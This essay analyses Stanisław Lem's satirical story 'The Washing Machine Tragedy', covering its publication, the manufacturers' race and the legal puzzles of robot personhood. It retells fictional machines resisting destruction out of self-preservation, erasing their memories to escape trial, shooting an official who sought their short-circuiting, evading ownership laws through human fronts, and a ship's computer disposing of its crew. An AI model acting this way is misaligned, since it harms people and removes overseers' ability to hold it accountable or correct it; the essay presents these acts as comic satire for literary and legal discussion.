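# Stanisław Lem's "The Washing Machine Tragedy" and the law of robot personhood

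## The story, its publication and the contest between two manufacturers

"The Washing Machine Tragedy" (in Polish "Tragedia pralnicza") is a comic science-fiction story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, first published in 1963. It begins with a commercial rivalry that turns washing machines into thinking, human-looking beings. In most of the rest, the United States Congress and the courts try and fail to settle whether such a machine is legally a person, a piece of property or something else.

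Lem (1921–2006) came from Lwów, now Lviv in Ukraine, and trained as a doctor before he turned to writing. SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław* credits him with more than two dozen science-fiction titles and translations into at least thirty languages. His best-known novel is *Solaris* (1961). He also wrote non-fiction about cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His largest work of that kind, *Summa technologiae*, came out in 1964, a year after "The Washing Machine Tragedy".

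The story's narrator is Ijon Tichy, a space traveller whose adventures Lem wrote over several decades in two series, the numbered "voyages" and the "Memoirs of Ijon Tichy". The early Tichy tells tall tales in the manner of Baron Münchhausen, the boastful hero of eighteenth-century German comic stories. Jarzebski (1986), in *Stanislaw Lem's STAR DIARIES*, observes that by the time of the Memoirs he has given up this role and become more of a witness. "The Washing Machine Tragedy" is the fifth of the Memoirs. The first four are named after three professors and a physicist. In the fifth, two firms take the scientist's place, and for most of the story Tichy follows events as any newspaper reader would.

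Lem's story, titled *Mosógéptragédia* in the Hungarian edition, starts with two rival washing-machine manufacturers, Snodgrass and Nuddlegg (Newton in English). They outbid each other with ever cleverer models until the machines think, pass for human beings and take to crime. Congress responds with the Mac Flacon Acts, a series of statutes that each amend the last, but somebody finds a way round every new one. Machines grow rich, hire human servants, multiply and riot over spare parts, and one sits in the Senate in disguise. The automatic equipment aboard spaceships mutinies and turns to piracy. Then Katody Mattrass, a self-taught philosopher who believes that humanity exists only to build its electronic successors, flies to the Crab Nebula and converts himself into a mass of robots hundreds of miles long. The State Department tries one legal theory after another against him, and his lawyer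 defeats them all. At a large meeting of the bar on the case, searches with a compass and then an X-ray machine expose speaker after speaker as a robot, and finally the chairman. Tichy, left alone among the abandoned briefcases and bowler hats, goes home.

The ending includes an in-joke for readers of the series. Tichy dates the affair to just after his return from the Eleventh Voyage. On that voyage he disguised himself as a robot to visit a planet of hostile robots, and discovered that all the others were humans in disguise too.

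### Publication

Author Wars' *V*, an online bibliographic record titled with the story's number in the cycle, dates the first printing to 1963. The story appeared in *Noc księżycowa* ("Lunar Night"), a collection of stories and television scripts published by Wydawnictwo Literackie. Author Wars' *Noc księżycowa* gives the print run as 10,000 copies, a figure from the 1981 Lem bibliography by Franz Rottensteiner and Klaus Staemmler. SF Encyclopedia dates the collection to 1963 in the body of its article but to 1961 in the checklist below. The earlier date is probably a mistake, perhaps repeated from the entry for *Księga robotów* ("The Book of the Robots") on the line above.

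Citations often date the story to 1971, the year of the expanded *Dzienniki gwiazdowe* (*The Star Diaries*), in which Lem collected his Tichy stories, but it was already eight years old by then. A Hungarian translation came out in 1965 and a German one, "Die Waschmaschinentragödie", in 1968. BookBrainz's entry for the German version lists Caesar Rymarowicz as translator. Croatian and Spanish translations followed in 1976 and 1978.

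The story reached English readers last. Joel Stern and Maria Swiecicka-Ziemianek translated it for *Memoirs of a Space Traveler: Further Reminiscences of Ijon Tichy*, which Harcourt Brace Jovanovich published in New York. SF Encyclopedia dates the book to 1982, while Author Wars' *V (The Washing Machine Tragedy)* dates the English text of the story to 1981. An earlier magazine printing would explain the gap, and there are hints of one. Author Wars' *Stanislaw Lem* lists a second English item for 1981, "The Washing-Machine Tragedy", with a hyphen and without the Roman numeral, and Author Wars' *Project Genesis* places another Lem story in the November 2, 1981 issue of *The New Yorker*. But the entry for the hyphenated item names no magazine, so a separate printing is only a reasonable guess. Harvest, Northwestern University Press and, in Britain, Mandarin have since published paperbacks of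 the *Memoirs*, and Hive's *Memoirs of a Space Traveler*, a bookseller's listing, shows another from the MIT Press.

### The product race

Tichy thinks Newton probably started the contest. Newton's new washer separates white laundry from coloured, then washes, wrings, presses, darns and hems it, embroiders the owner's monogram and sews uplifting maxims onto the towels. The sample maxim in Stern and Swiecicka-Ziemianek's English version is "The early robot catches the oilcan"; the Hungarian translator used a rhyme promising that a robot will serve whoever is up at dawn. Snodgrass responds with a washer that composes quatrains for the embroidery, suited to the customer's cultural level and taste. Newton's next model embroiders sonnets, and Snodgrass follows with one that keeps the family conversation going during breaks in television programmes.

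At this point Newton tries to stop. He takes out full-page advertisements with a picture of a sneering, bug-eyed washer, the question "Do you want your washing-machine to be smarter than you?" and the answer, of course not. Snodgrass ignores him. In the next quarter he introduces a machine that does the laundry, knits, converses, does the children's homework, makes economic forecasts for the household, and gives Freudian interpretations of dreams. It also cures complexes, including gerontophagy (the eating of the old), while the customer waits.

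Newton gives in and launches the Superbard, a washer with a fine alto voice that writes verse, recites, sings lullabies, puts babies on the potty and compliments the ladies. Snodgrass responds with a washer that gives lectures, using the slogan that it will make its owner an Einstein. This is the first real failure in the race. Sales fall 35 percent by the end of the quarter, and Snodgrass's industrial spies report that Newton is preparing a dancing washer.

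Facing ruin, Snodgrass pays $350,000 for the necessary rights and builds a washer for bachelors in the shape of the platinum-blonde film star Mayne Jansfield, and a black one modelled on Phirley McPhaine. The names play on those of Jayne Mansfield and Shirley MacLaine. Sales jump 87 percent at once. If this rise and the earlier 35 percent fall refer to the same turnover, it dropped from 100 to 65 and then rose to about 122, more than recovering the loss caused by the lectures.

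Newton now appeals to Congress, to public opinion and to two leagues, one of Daughters of the Revolution and one of virgins and matrons. The appeals fail, and Snodgrass keeps filling the shops with ever more attractive washers of both sexes. Newton responds by making washers to order. The customer sends a photograph, chooses the build and colouring, and receives a machine that looks like the person in the picture.

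By now the machines hardly wash. The remaining makers of ordinary laundry equipment run advertisements, which everyone ignores, pointing out that a Mayne or a Phirley holds barely a dozen handkerchiefs, or one pillowcase, because machinery unrelated to laundry fills the rest of the interior. They add that automated washing ought to have strengthened family life. But customers are using the machines to deceive their spouses, and the machines are leading the young astray and teaching children bad language.

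### Why neither firm can stop

The joke depends on each move being sensible by itself. Once Snodgrass sells quatrains, a washer with ready-made maxims is outdated, and Newton must match the quatrains or lose his customers. When Newton answers with sonnets, Snodgrass faces the same choice. Each new feature becomes the minimum for the next season, so a firm that adds nothing falls behind.

This race differs from one over spin speed because the new features require the machines to understand people. A machine that fits a verse to a household's taste has to form some judgement of the household, one that keeps up a conversation has to follow it, and one that treats complexes needs a working idea of the human mind. Neither manufacturer sets out to build a thinking being. The machines gradually gain intelligence as a by-product of these selling points, along with the ability to act without instructions,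 which no customer in the story asks for.

Newton twice tries to end the contest while Snodgrass is winning it, through an advertisement and an appeal to Congress, but neither binds Snodgrass. Newton also loses time by advertising, because Snodgrass spends the following quarter on a better machine. Only a rule that applied to both firms could have helped Newton, but by the time Congress finishes deliberating, the market is already full of the machines in question.

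The 35 percent fall also shows that buyers do not simply reward cleverness. They like a washer that does the children's homework and flatters the ladies, but reject one that offers to educate them in the shop. Newton's advertisement was right that people did not want a washing machine to make them feel stupid, but he was wrong to suppose that they would therefore want a simpler machine, since a charming one suited them just as well. Snodgrass learns this from his sales figures, and from then on the manufacturers compete to make their machines more seductive.

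Tichy later remarks that the manufacturers had apparently not foreseen the consequences of constantly improving their goods. He is referring to the machines' habit of reproducing, which the brakes and "de-eroticisers" sold by both firms fail to curb. For once, the big producers act together, secretly agreeing to restrict the supply of spare parts. As a result, crippled and stammering washers form endless queues outside the shops, riots follow, and after dark gangs strip peaceable kitchen robots for components and leave the casings on the pavement. An agreement between the firms might have ended the race at the sonnet stage, but they reach this one only after the machines can suffer from it.

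### A satire of capitalism?

In the permit for the 1954 collection that contained Tichy's early adventures, Poland's communist censors described them as a satire of capitalist society and overlooked many parallels with communist society. Those stories are nine years older than "The Washing Machine Tragedy", so the permit is evidence of how Lem's comedy got into print, but not of how anyone read this one. Lem had also written to suit official taste at least once, in "The Twenty-sixth and Last Voyage", a pro-communist Cold War satire in which Tichy ends up before the House Un-American Activities Committee. It appeared in the 1957 *Star Diaries*, and Lem never reprinted it.

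Plenty in the story would have satisfied such a censor. It is set in America, with dollars, gangsters and *Time* magazine. Firms employ spies, buy the likenesses of actresses and advertise without shame. Some members of Congress side with big industry over the spare-parts agreement, and washers besiege the building to demand that Congress enforce the antitrust laws, which forbid such agreements. Newton, as a progressive employer, gives washing machines 30 percent of the seats on his supervisory board, and his business flourishes. The best evidence is the race between the manufacturers, because competition ought to produce better washing but instead produces a washer with room for only a dozen handkerchiefs.

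This reading fits the first half of the story much better than the second. After the manufacturers drop out, the comedy is about officials who try to get rid of an awkward fact by reclassifying it, and a Polish reader in 1963 could find such officials in Poland as well as in America. Jarzebski identifies the presumptuousness of the intellect as a common theme of the whole cycle, and this applies to the lawyers at least as well as to the salesmen.

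### Persons, things and liability

The legal half of the story depends on a few terms that have a narrower meaning in law than in ordinary speech. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties of its own, including human beings and companies. If a founder runs her bakery as a company, the company owns the oven, rents the shop and owes the miller for flour. The oven still belongs to the company if she sells her shares. Legal personality determines who owns property, who owes debts and who can sue. It does not imply that the bakery thinks or feels.

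Liability means being legally answerable for harm or an offence. If the bakery's bread makes customers ill, they can claim compensation from the company, which pays out of its own funds, and the founder ordinarily loses no more than she put in. If the company broke food-safety laws, many legal systems also allow a court to convict and fine it. The oven is never liable, because it is a thing. If it explodes, the people injured seek compensation from whoever owned it, used it carelessly or built it badly.

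Limited legal personality is a status between those of the company and the oven. It makes something a legal person for some purposes only, such as standing trial, without the full set of rights. The bakery would have this status if a legislature let courts prosecute it but forbade it to own property. A court could not then collect a fine from the bakery, because it would not be allowed to own money. Lem's Congress chooses limited legal personality for its thinking machines in the second of the Mac Flacon Acts. The European Parliament had a similar status in mind in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons".

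Newton's first washer plainly belongs in the same category as the oven. If it scorches a shirt, the owner complains to Newton. The later models can act on their own, and they conspire with criminals without their owners' knowledge. One of them, the Shotomatic, is an armoured washer supposedly made for children playing at cowboys and Indians, but after a small alteration it fires continuously and destroys any target. When two gangs fight in the streets of New York, the Empire State Building blows up and the two sides lose more than 120 heavily armed kitchen appliances. An owner may have known nothing about it, and the manufacturer sold the washer as a toy. The washer that did the shooting is still a thing, so no court can try it. Senator Mac Flacon's first Act deals with the owner's position.

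## The robot statutes and how each one is evaded

Each amendment to the Mac Flacon Act adds its sponsors' names to the title. By the end it has thirteen surnames and is called the Mac Flacon-Glumbkin-Ramphorney-Hmurling-Piaffka-Snowman-Fitolis-Birmingdraque-Phootley-Caropka-Phalseley-Groggerner-Maydanski Act. The early amendments are meant to make someone responsible for the machines' crimes. A later one deals with insane machines, and the last covers what machines may own.

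### Crimes, owners and scrap

Under Senator Mac Flacon's original Act, an owner is not liable for offences that his intelligent appliances commit without his knowledge and consent. This is fair to an owner whose washer joins a gang without his knowledge. But owners soon begin to secretly arrange with their washers and spin-dryers for the machines to commit offences, then escape punishment by pleading the Act in court.

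As written, the Act does not protect these owners. A man who plans a robbery with his washer knows about the robbery and consents to it, so the exemption does not apply to him. He escapes because nobody can prove the agreement. The only other party is the washer, which at this stage is legally a thing and cannot testify. Congress targets the machine, though it could have required owners to prove their ignorance or made them liable whatever they knew, as the common law does with someone who keeps a tiger.

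The Mac Flacon-Glumbkin Act gives intelligent appliances limited legal personality, chiefly in criminal law. The standard penalty is forced washing or floor polishing, the work people originally bought the machines to do, for 5, 10, 25 or 250 years. A court can also withhold a machine's oil and order corporal punishment, including a short circuit. The 250-year maximum is from the Hungarian translation. In Jadwiga Maurizio's Spanish translation, *Diarios de las estrellas* (1985), the maximum is 50 years.

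Humperlson's washing machine is accused of numerous robberies. He takes it apart before the trial, leaving the court with a heap of wires and coils. The trick works because the Act gave the machine a person's duty to answer a charge but not a person's right to stay in one piece. Humperlson broke no law by dismantling his own washing machine, though he would have faced a murder trial if he had cut up a human defendant.

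Congress responds by adding Ramphorney's amendment, which makes it an offence to alter an electronic brain that is facing proceedings. This stops others from doing what Humperlson did, but because the amendment covers only accused machines, a washer indicted for robbery is better protected from alteration than one that has never broken the law. Nobody in the story remarks on this odd result.

Hindendrupl's machine is a washer in the Hungarian translation and a dishwasher in the Spanish. It puts on its owner's suits, promises to marry various women and swindles them out of money. When the police catch it in the act, it takes itself apart in front of the astonished detectives. This erases its memory of what it did, and the authorities conclude that they cannot punish it.

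Ramphorney's amendment fails here for two reasons. The police have only just caught the machine, so there may be no proceedings yet for it to obstruct. Even if the amendment applies, the offender is the machine itself, which is now a heap on the floor and can't be tried. A rule against tampering with the accused is useful against an owner or an accomplice, who can still be tried.

Losing his memory would not have helped a human swindler. In 1959, four years before Lem published the story, Günther Podola stood trial in London for shooting a detective and said he remembered nothing. The jury did not believe him, and the Court of Criminal Appeal held that even genuine amnesia would not have made him unfit for trial. Lem's officials are closer to John Locke, who argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that a person extends only as far back as their consciousness of past actions. Locke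 accepted that courts punish a drunkard for things he has forgotten, but said they do so because they cannot tell real forgetting from pretended. There was no such doubt about Hindendrupl's machine, because several policemen watched its memory come apart. The argument from forgetting is therefore stronger for a machine than for a human, but it still requires accepting Locke's view over that of the Court of Criminal Appeal.

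The next amendment, by Hmurling and Piaffka, requires that any electronic brain that dismantles itself to escape justice be scrapped. Tichy reports that this seemed certain to deter the machines, since like all rational beings they have an instinct of self-preservation. But the criminal washers' accomplices buy the scrap and put the machines back together.

This does not fit well with the Hindendrupl case. If a rebuilt washer is the same individual as before, the court could have hired an electrician, rebuilt Hindendrupl's machine and tried it. If the rebuilt washer is somebody new, scrapping ends the old one, and a machine that values its life should fear scrapping as much as Congress hoped. The criminals need the first answer for the scrapyard and the second for the trial, and the authorities let them rely on both. Congress could have avoided the question by melting the scrap before selling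 it.

A proposed bill would ban the resurrection of scrapped machines. A congressional committee approves it, but Senator Guggenshyne blocks it and is exposed shortly afterwards as a washing machine. Congress is then free to pass the bill, but it does not come up again. Instead, every member is tapped before each session with a two-and-a-half-pound iron hammer to check what they are made of, presumably because nobody could tell from Guggenshyne's work as a senator that he was a machine.

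### The Murderson case

Murderson's washer tears up his shirts, and its whistling spoils radio reception throughout the neighbourhood. It makes indecent proposals to the elderly and to minors, and it telephones people in its owner's name to get money out of them. It invites the neighbours' washers and floor polishers to see its stamp collection and behaves immorally with them, and in its spare time it wanders and begs.

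In court the washer produces a certificate from a qualified electrical engineer named Crammphouss, stating that it is insane at times and then imagines that it is human. The court's own experts agree, and the court acquits it. As soon as it hears the verdict, the washer pulls out a Luger and kills with three shots the prosecutor's assistant, who had asked for a short circuit. (In the Spanish version the victim is the prosecutor himself.) The police arrest the washer, and it gets out on bail. The officials decide that they cannot charge it, because the verdict has established its insanity, and cannot confine it, because no asylum takes washing machines.

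The first half of this dilemma fails under ordinary law, because an insanity verdict concerns the defendant's state of mind at the time of the act charged and does not excuse later acts. English judges set out the classic test in 1843, after Daniel M'Naghten shot the prime minister's secretary, and most American states still used some form of it when Lem wrote. Under that test, a court presumes that the accused is sane unless the defence shows that, at the time of the act, a disease of the mind kept him from knowing what he was doing or from knowing that it was wrong. The acquittal therefore protects Murderson's washer from a second trial over the shirts and the telephone calls, but a court trying it for the shooting would again presume it sane.

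The washer would have trouble rebutting that presumption. Its certificate covers only some of the time, so the defence would have to show that the shooting happened during a bad spell. The washer had brought a loaded pistol to court and used it on the official who wanted it short-circuited, which suggests a grudge and some planning. Its delusion would not help either, because the judges of 1843 added that a court should treat a man with a partial delusion as if the facts he imagines were real. The washer imagines that it is a human being, and a human being who shoots a prosecutor's assistant for asking for a heavy sentence is guilty of murder. By that reasoning, the first court should not have acquitted it either, because a human being who obtains money by impersonation is guilty of fraud.

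The bail makes no sense by the officials' own reasoning, because bail is security for appearing at a trial and they have decided that there can be no trial.

The second half of the dilemma is more convincing. A court that found a human defendant insane would normally have sent him to a secure hospital, not released him. Lem's Congress has made machines answerable to the criminal courts without creating any of the institutions those courts rely on. The Act that adds the names of Snowman and Fitolis fills this gap with special institutions and compulsory confinement for perverse washers, floor polishers and other machines. It is the only criminal measure in the series for which Lem supplies no evasion, perhaps because it does not depend on blame. The authorities can lock up a machine if they find that it is dangerous now, whatever it remembers and whoever planned the crime.

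Murderson's verdict, meanwhile, creates an enormous demand for insane electronic brains, and some manufacturers start to build defective ones on purpose. They begin with the Sadomat for sadists and the Masomat for masochists. Newton follows with a universal model that can give or take a beating. It has an inflammable attachment for pyromaniacs and iron legs for customers who fall in love with statues. Tichy dismisses the report that Newton is also preparing a Narcissmatic as a rumour spread by malicious competitors.

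Lem does not explain why the verdict should make insane machines so popular, but the statutes suggest a reason. Mac Flacon's Act protects an owner who did not know what his machine would do, and insanity protects the machine. If a buyer gets a washer that is certified insane and avoids learning what it will do, nobody is liable for the damage. A buyer who ordered the machine because it was violent could hardly claim this protection.

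### Property, copyright and fronts

Most of the machines are sane, and once they notice that they are now legal persons, they begin to use their constitutional rights. They found a society for worship without humans and a league for electronic equality, and they hold a Miss Universe contest for washing machines.

Congress created a limited personality in the Glumbkin amendment only so that courts could punish machines. But a trial brings some rights with it. Murderson's washer could submit evidence, benefit from the court's experts and apply for bail, which would all be pointless for a thing. In the Hungarian text, Lem also has Congress grant the status "chiefly" in criminal law, which leaves room for claims in other fields. Congress now has to take rights away one at a time.

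Senator Groggerner deprives intelligent appliances of the right to acquire real estate, and Congressman Caropka then deprives them of copyright in the fine arts. Washers with literary talent hire less gifted writers for a small fee and publish their own essays, novels and plays under the writers' names. This works because copyright belongs to the author, and the public takes the author to be whoever is named on the title page. The ban changes the name on the title page, but the machines' output and most of their income stay the same.

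Caropka's ban can also be avoided without trickery, because it covers the fine arts, while inventions come under patent law. Later in the story, one of Newton's products, the Washomatic, invents a way to make spare parts from substitute materials and patents it.

Under the final Act, the one with thirteen names, an intelligent appliance cannot own itself. It belongs to the human who bought or built it, and its descendants belong to the owners of the parent appliances. People generally believe that this radical wording covers every possibility and that no legally insoluble situation can arise again.

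The rule on descendants resembles the old rule for livestock, under which a calf belongs to whoever owns the cow, except that the owners of both parents share the offspring. Suppose each original machine has one owner, and every later machine has two parents with no owners in common. The first generation born under the Act then has two owners per machine, the second has four, and the tenth has 1,024. Any of these owners might claim the use of the machine. Lem does not pursue this, though he mentions that the machines are multiplying beyond anyone's control.

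He is more interested in how rich machines avoid the Act. It is an open secret that electronic brains that have made fortunes on the stock exchange, or in shadier business, are doing as well as ever. They trade through sham companies whose members are nominally human. Many people make money by acting as fronts, renting out their legal personality to a machine. The electronic millionaires also employ living secretaries, footmen, technicians, accountants and even washerwomen.

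A front separates legal title from control. Suppose a machine wants a block of flats. It finds a man willing to sign, gives him the purchase money and pays him a regular fee. He is the legal owner, with his name on the deed, and the tenants pay him. By private agreement, he does what the machine tells him and passes on the rent. This does not break Groggerner's ban, because no machine has acquired real estate.

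The story doesn't address a weakness in this arrangement. If a front keeps the rent, the machine cannot sue him, because it would have to tell the court that it had bought the flats illegally. It has to rely on fear, or on the fee being worth more to him than the chance to steal the building. Machines with gangster friends may find it easy to frighten him. Still, any front could steal from the machine or inform on it, so the ban makes owning property riskier for machines even though it doesn't stop them.

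The machines need fronts even more against their human owners. A man who owns a washer has a good argument that he also owns its earnings, so a washer that has made a million on the stock exchange would do well to keep the money in somebody else's name.

The manufacturers' agreement to restrict spare parts hurts the machines more than any of these statutes, because a machine that needs a new bearing cannot get around the shortage by putting another name on a document. But the shortage starts a trade in parts from illegal workshops, which the washers' associations help to finance. Members of Congress who side with the manufacturers receive anonymous letters threatening to remove parts they need to live. *Time* magazine calls this unfair because human parts are not interchangeable.

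### Why the statutes fail

Almost every rule in the series turns on a fact that the people or machines it is meant to control can rearrange for themselves.

| Rule or ruling | What the outcome depends on | How somebody changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Mac Flacon | What anyone can prove the owner knew | The owner makes his agreement in secret |
| Glumbkin amendment | The accused machine is in one piece | Humperlson takes it apart |
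| Ramphorney amendment | Somebody other than the accused does the tampering | Hindendrupl's machine dismantles itself and loses its memory |
| Hmurling-Piaffka amendment | Scrap remains scrap | Accomplices buy it and rebuild the machine |
| Bill against rebuilding | The legislators are human | A washing machine sits in the Senate |
| Murderson verdict | The machine is insane | Firms build insane machines to order |
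| Caropka's copyright ban | The name on the title page | The washer hires a writer |
| Groggerner's ban and the final Act | The name on the deed or the company | The machine pays a front |

Lem's rules fail because the facts they depend on can change while the harm stays the same. Humperlson's washer has still robbed its victims when it is a heap of coils, and a machine has still written the novel when a man's name is on the cover. Plenty of sound laws also depend on facts that people can change, so that alone doesn't explain the failure. A driver who slows down to avoid a speeding fine, for example, has done what the legislature wanted.

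Better drafting would clearly have helped in some places. If owners were liable regardless of what they knew, secret agreements would not protect them. But an owner would probably then transfer his washer to a penniless front before the robbery, leaving the victims with nobody worth suing. Congress could address this by requiring insurance for every machine, as legislatures do for cars, so that victims could be compensated whoever held the title. Such a rule is harder to evade because applying it requires very little information about the machine or its owner.

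Real courts can also do more than Lem's to stop these evasions. They can disregard a sham transaction and ask who controls the property, and they can convict people of conspiracy on circumstantial evidence such as payments and telephone calls. Lem's judges read every statute literally and wait for Congress to amend it. Several of the evasions would fail before a judge who considered the statute's purpose. But a judge who looks beyond the paperwork still has to find out who is really giving the orders, which is difficult in the story because a washing machine can sit in the Senate undetected until someone hits it with a hammer.

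### A person to punish and a thing to own

The final Act supplements the earlier ones without repealing them. A washer is therefore still both a person whom a court can sentence to 25 years and property that its owner can sell. Later in the story, the Spanish translation describes Mac Flacon's law as an annex to the provisions on movable property, and adds that electronic brains count as movables even if they have no legs. The Hungarian translation has "immovable", which is probably a slip, since it would put a washer in the same class as a house.

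The combination is unjust but not contradictory. The slave states of the American South treated human beings as property and also tried and hanged them for crimes. Some of those states compensated the owner after an execution because the punishment had destroyed his property. Lem's Congress has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a court sentences a washer to 25 years of forced washing, the owner loses his machine, even though Mac Flacon's Act may have cleared him of liability for the same offence. He therefore has good reason to do what Humperlson did, or to help his washer escape.

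Companies also have owners, but this doesn't cause the same problem because a company pays its fines out of its own assets. A washer under the final Act has no secure assets of its own, so the court can take only its body and its time, which belong to someone else.

In court, each side calls the robot a person or a thing, whichever suits its case. Humperlson's washer escapes trial because it is a thing, which its owner may take apart, though dismantling it would have been a crime if it were fully a person. Murderson's washer is a person with a verdict in its favour, so it cannot be destroyed. If it had been only a thing, the authorities could have destroyed it after the shooting without asking about its mind. Congress wanted to punish robots as persons while letting buyers own them as property, and so it gave the defence two sets of arguments.

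The laws also assume that a human being will remain human, so no amendment covers a citizen who turns himself into machines. The fronts rely on this assumption as much as Congress does, because all they have to rent out is their status as humans.

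## The man who turned himself into robots

When Congress passed its Act, which bears thirteen names, it did not foresee Katody Mattrass. Lem introduces him as a self-taught philosopher and born fantasist who founded a school of "cybernophiles". They teach that the Creator made humans as scaffolding, to build electronic brains more perfect than themselves, and that once those brains exist, it is a plain misunderstanding for humanity to go on existing. Mattrass's followers set up a religious order for electronic contemplation and shelter robots with something on their conscience.

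Many robots have rebelled by now. The computer of the spaceship *Bozydar* has got rid of its crew and passengers, settled on an uninhabited planet, multiplied and founded a state of robots. A slammed door is enough to make a ship's refrigerator rebel. One such refrigerator, the Deep Freezer, turns pirate and robs passengers of their jewellery until Constablomatic XG-17, a police robot, shoots it. As a reward, the police robot goes on permanent display in an office window in New York.

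Mattrass wants to free the robots from humanity altogether. He first consults several eminent jurists, then buys a spaceship and leaves for the Crab Nebula.

On the morning of 29 August, the newspapers print a message from a police patrol that has found an object in the nebula. It measures 520 by 80 by 37 miles and moves as if swimming breaststroke. The afternoon editions report that the object is a man, with a trunk, a head, arms and legs. He waved when he saw the police, then turned his back.

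He answers over the radio in chorus. He says he is the former Katody Mattrass, who arrived two years ago and has turned himself into robots, partly with local materials. He intends to go on multiplying, slowly but steadily, because it suits him, and asks the police not to disturb him. The commander pretends to be satisfied, hides his ship behind a passing cloud of meteors and watches. The giant divides into pieces no bigger than ordinary people, and the pieces gather into a ball like a small planet. The commander comes out and asks whether he is talking to a robot or a human being. Mattrass replies that he is not a robot, because he comes from a human being, and not a human being, because he has rebuilt himself as robots.

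In this answer, Mattrass applies a different test to each label. He cites his human origin to deny being a robot, and the fact that he is made of robots to deny being human. His lawyer later switches tests in the same way.

Passing ships then pick up scraps of talk in which Mattrass calls himself Katody the First and addresses other robots as a man might address his own hands or feet. Rumours of a new state reach the State Department, whose patrols get evasive answers about Mattrass's nationality. He has harmed nobody so far, but the Department fears the precedent because it cannot tell what others will do if he goes unpunished.

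### Movables and immovables

The authorities decide to stop him, but an official operation needs a legal name. The Mac Flacon Acts treat electronic brains as movables, whether or not they have legs. The Spanish version completes the joke by saying that celestial bodies count as immovables although they move. This confirms that the Hungarian "immovable" for the brains is a slip, because the sentence about celestial bodies opens with "but" and would otherwise have nothing to contrast with. The Spanish also adds a pun, since *muebles* means both movables and furniture.

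Many real legal systems distinguish immovable property, meaning land and whatever is fixed to it, from movable property, and apply different rules to the sale, inheritance and seizure of each. The classification has little to do with actual motion, since a ship in dry dock is movable and a field is immovable even though it travels round the Sun with the Earth. Mattrass is hard to classify because he can change from a collection of movable things into land within a day. The officials have to ask whether anyone can arrest a planet, whether a gathering of robots can be a planet, and whether they are dealing with one robot or many.

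### Dead or alive

Mattrass's lawyer then presents a statement in which his client announces that he is leaving for the nebula to turn himself into robots. The Department's legal section concludes that Mattrass destroyed his living body by doing so and therefore committed suicide, which is no crime. It reasons that the robots that continue him belonged to him because he made them, and that they pass to the treasury because he left no heirs. A bailiff sets off for the nebula to seize and seal whatever he finds there.

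The lawyer picks up the word "continue" and argues that if the robots continue Mattrass, then he still exists and so has not killed himself. On this view, the robots are Mattrass himself rather than his property, and he has only altered his body as he pleased. The law doesn't punish people for that, and a court may not seize the robots any more than it may seize a man's gold teeth.

The lawyer's argument relies on two senses of "continue". A widow can continue her husband's bakery without keeping him alive. The Department needed the word to mean that the robots came after Mattrass, but the lawyer takes it to mean that they are Mattrass. He wins because the Department chose the word and never explains it, but he hasn't shown that his client survived. There is some evidence that Mattrass did, since the robots use his name and describe his journey. On Locke's view, which ties a person to the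 past he is conscious of, Mattrass may well be alive. However, a recording of his memories would give the same answers. The argument about the gold teeth depends entirely on whether he survived, since a court that thought him dead could treat the robots like the rest of his estate.

The Department next objects that a living person would then consist of lifeless parts. The lawyer produces a statement from Harvard's most eminent physicists, who agree that every living organism consists of atoms and that atoms are not alive. This reply is valid because the Department assumed that a living whole needs living parts, and every human body is a counterexample. Their statement does not prove that robots can make up a living person, since lifeless things such as gravel also consist of atoms, but the lawyer only had to defeat the objection. The two sides should not have been arguing about life anyway,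 since companies are legal persons without being alive, and Congress has already made washing machines answerable for their crimes.

### Products or children

The Department returns to its first ruling and replaces "continuation" with "products". This is its best move in the case, because a product need not be the same individual as its maker. The lawyer answers with a new declaration from Mattrass that the robots are his children. Parents make their children without owning them. If Mattrass did die, the robots would make up his estate, but they would also be the heirs the Department thought he lacked.

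The declaration also contradicts the lawyer's earlier position, because robots that are Mattrass cannot be his sons and daughters. Courts let a lawyer argue in the alternative that the robots are his client or, if they are not, his client's children. But Mattrass has told the patrol one thing and the Department another, both as plain facts about himself. The Department only had to point out the contradiction. It could also have relied on the final Mac Flacon Act, under which an intelligent appliance belongs to the human who built it, whatever he calls it. Instead it argues from family law, where it does much worse.

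First the Department demands the adoption papers, a clever trap because nobody can legally adopt a robot. The lawyer replies that Mattrass is the real father and so needs no adoption papers. The Department then says that a child must have a father and a mother. The lawyer has a statement ready from an electrical engineer, Melania Fortinbrass, that the persons in question came into the world through her close collaboration with Mattrass. "Close collaboration" could mean a love affair or a joint research project, and the lawyer needs the Department to think of a love affair even though Fortinbrass vouches only for the research.

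The Department sees through this and calls the pair parents only in a figurative sense, because their contribution was intellectual and family law requires a bodily one. When the lawyer asks what the difference is, the Department explains that producing a child is mostly physical and only slightly mental, whereas here it was the other way round. The lawyer then submits a certificate from experts in cybernetic obstetrics about the great physical effort Katody and Melania made to bring their offspring into the world. This is the crudest play on words in the case, because it treats the physical work of building something as the bodily contribution of a parent.

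Real courts have since had trouble with the Department's rule. In 1998 a California appeal court decided the Buzzanca case, about a girl born to a surrogate mother from an embryo supplied by anonymous donors. The couple who had arranged the birth had no biological tie to her and had separated before she was born. The court held that both were her lawful parents, because she would not have existed without their arrangement. Mattrass's lawyer could have cited that reasoning, but the girl was plainly a human child, and the court did not have to consider whether a machine could be one.

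The Department finally says outright that the acts that produce a child differ essentially from programming robots. The lawyer replies that parents, in a certain sense, also program their children during the preparatory and introductory operations, and he demands to know exactly how people must conceive a child to satisfy the letter of the law. "Program" is ambiguous here, since parents pass on genes without knowing what is in them, while an engineer writes instructions. But his demand is fair, because anyone who asserts an essential difference should be able to say what it is.

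The result is the Pink Book, an exhaustive reply with plates and topographical sketches. Its chief author is Professor Truppledrack, who at 89 is the most senior member of his profession in America. The lawyer objects that a man of his age must have forgotten important details and relied on hearsay. The objection is illogical, because an obstetrician's knowledge of reproduction doesn't depend on his own recent sexual experience. It still alarms the Department, which collects sworn statements from numerous fathers and mothers. The statements disagree on many points of the introductory phase, but this doesn't affect the definition the Department was looking for, since every account still involves an egg and a sperm cell.

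It considers objecting to what the supposed children are made of instead. The lawyer then starts a rumour that Mattrass has ordered 450,000 tons of veal from the Corned Beef Company, and the under-secretary drops the plan. If there are about 300,000 robots, as a speaker later estimates, the order would come to a ton and a half of veal for each.

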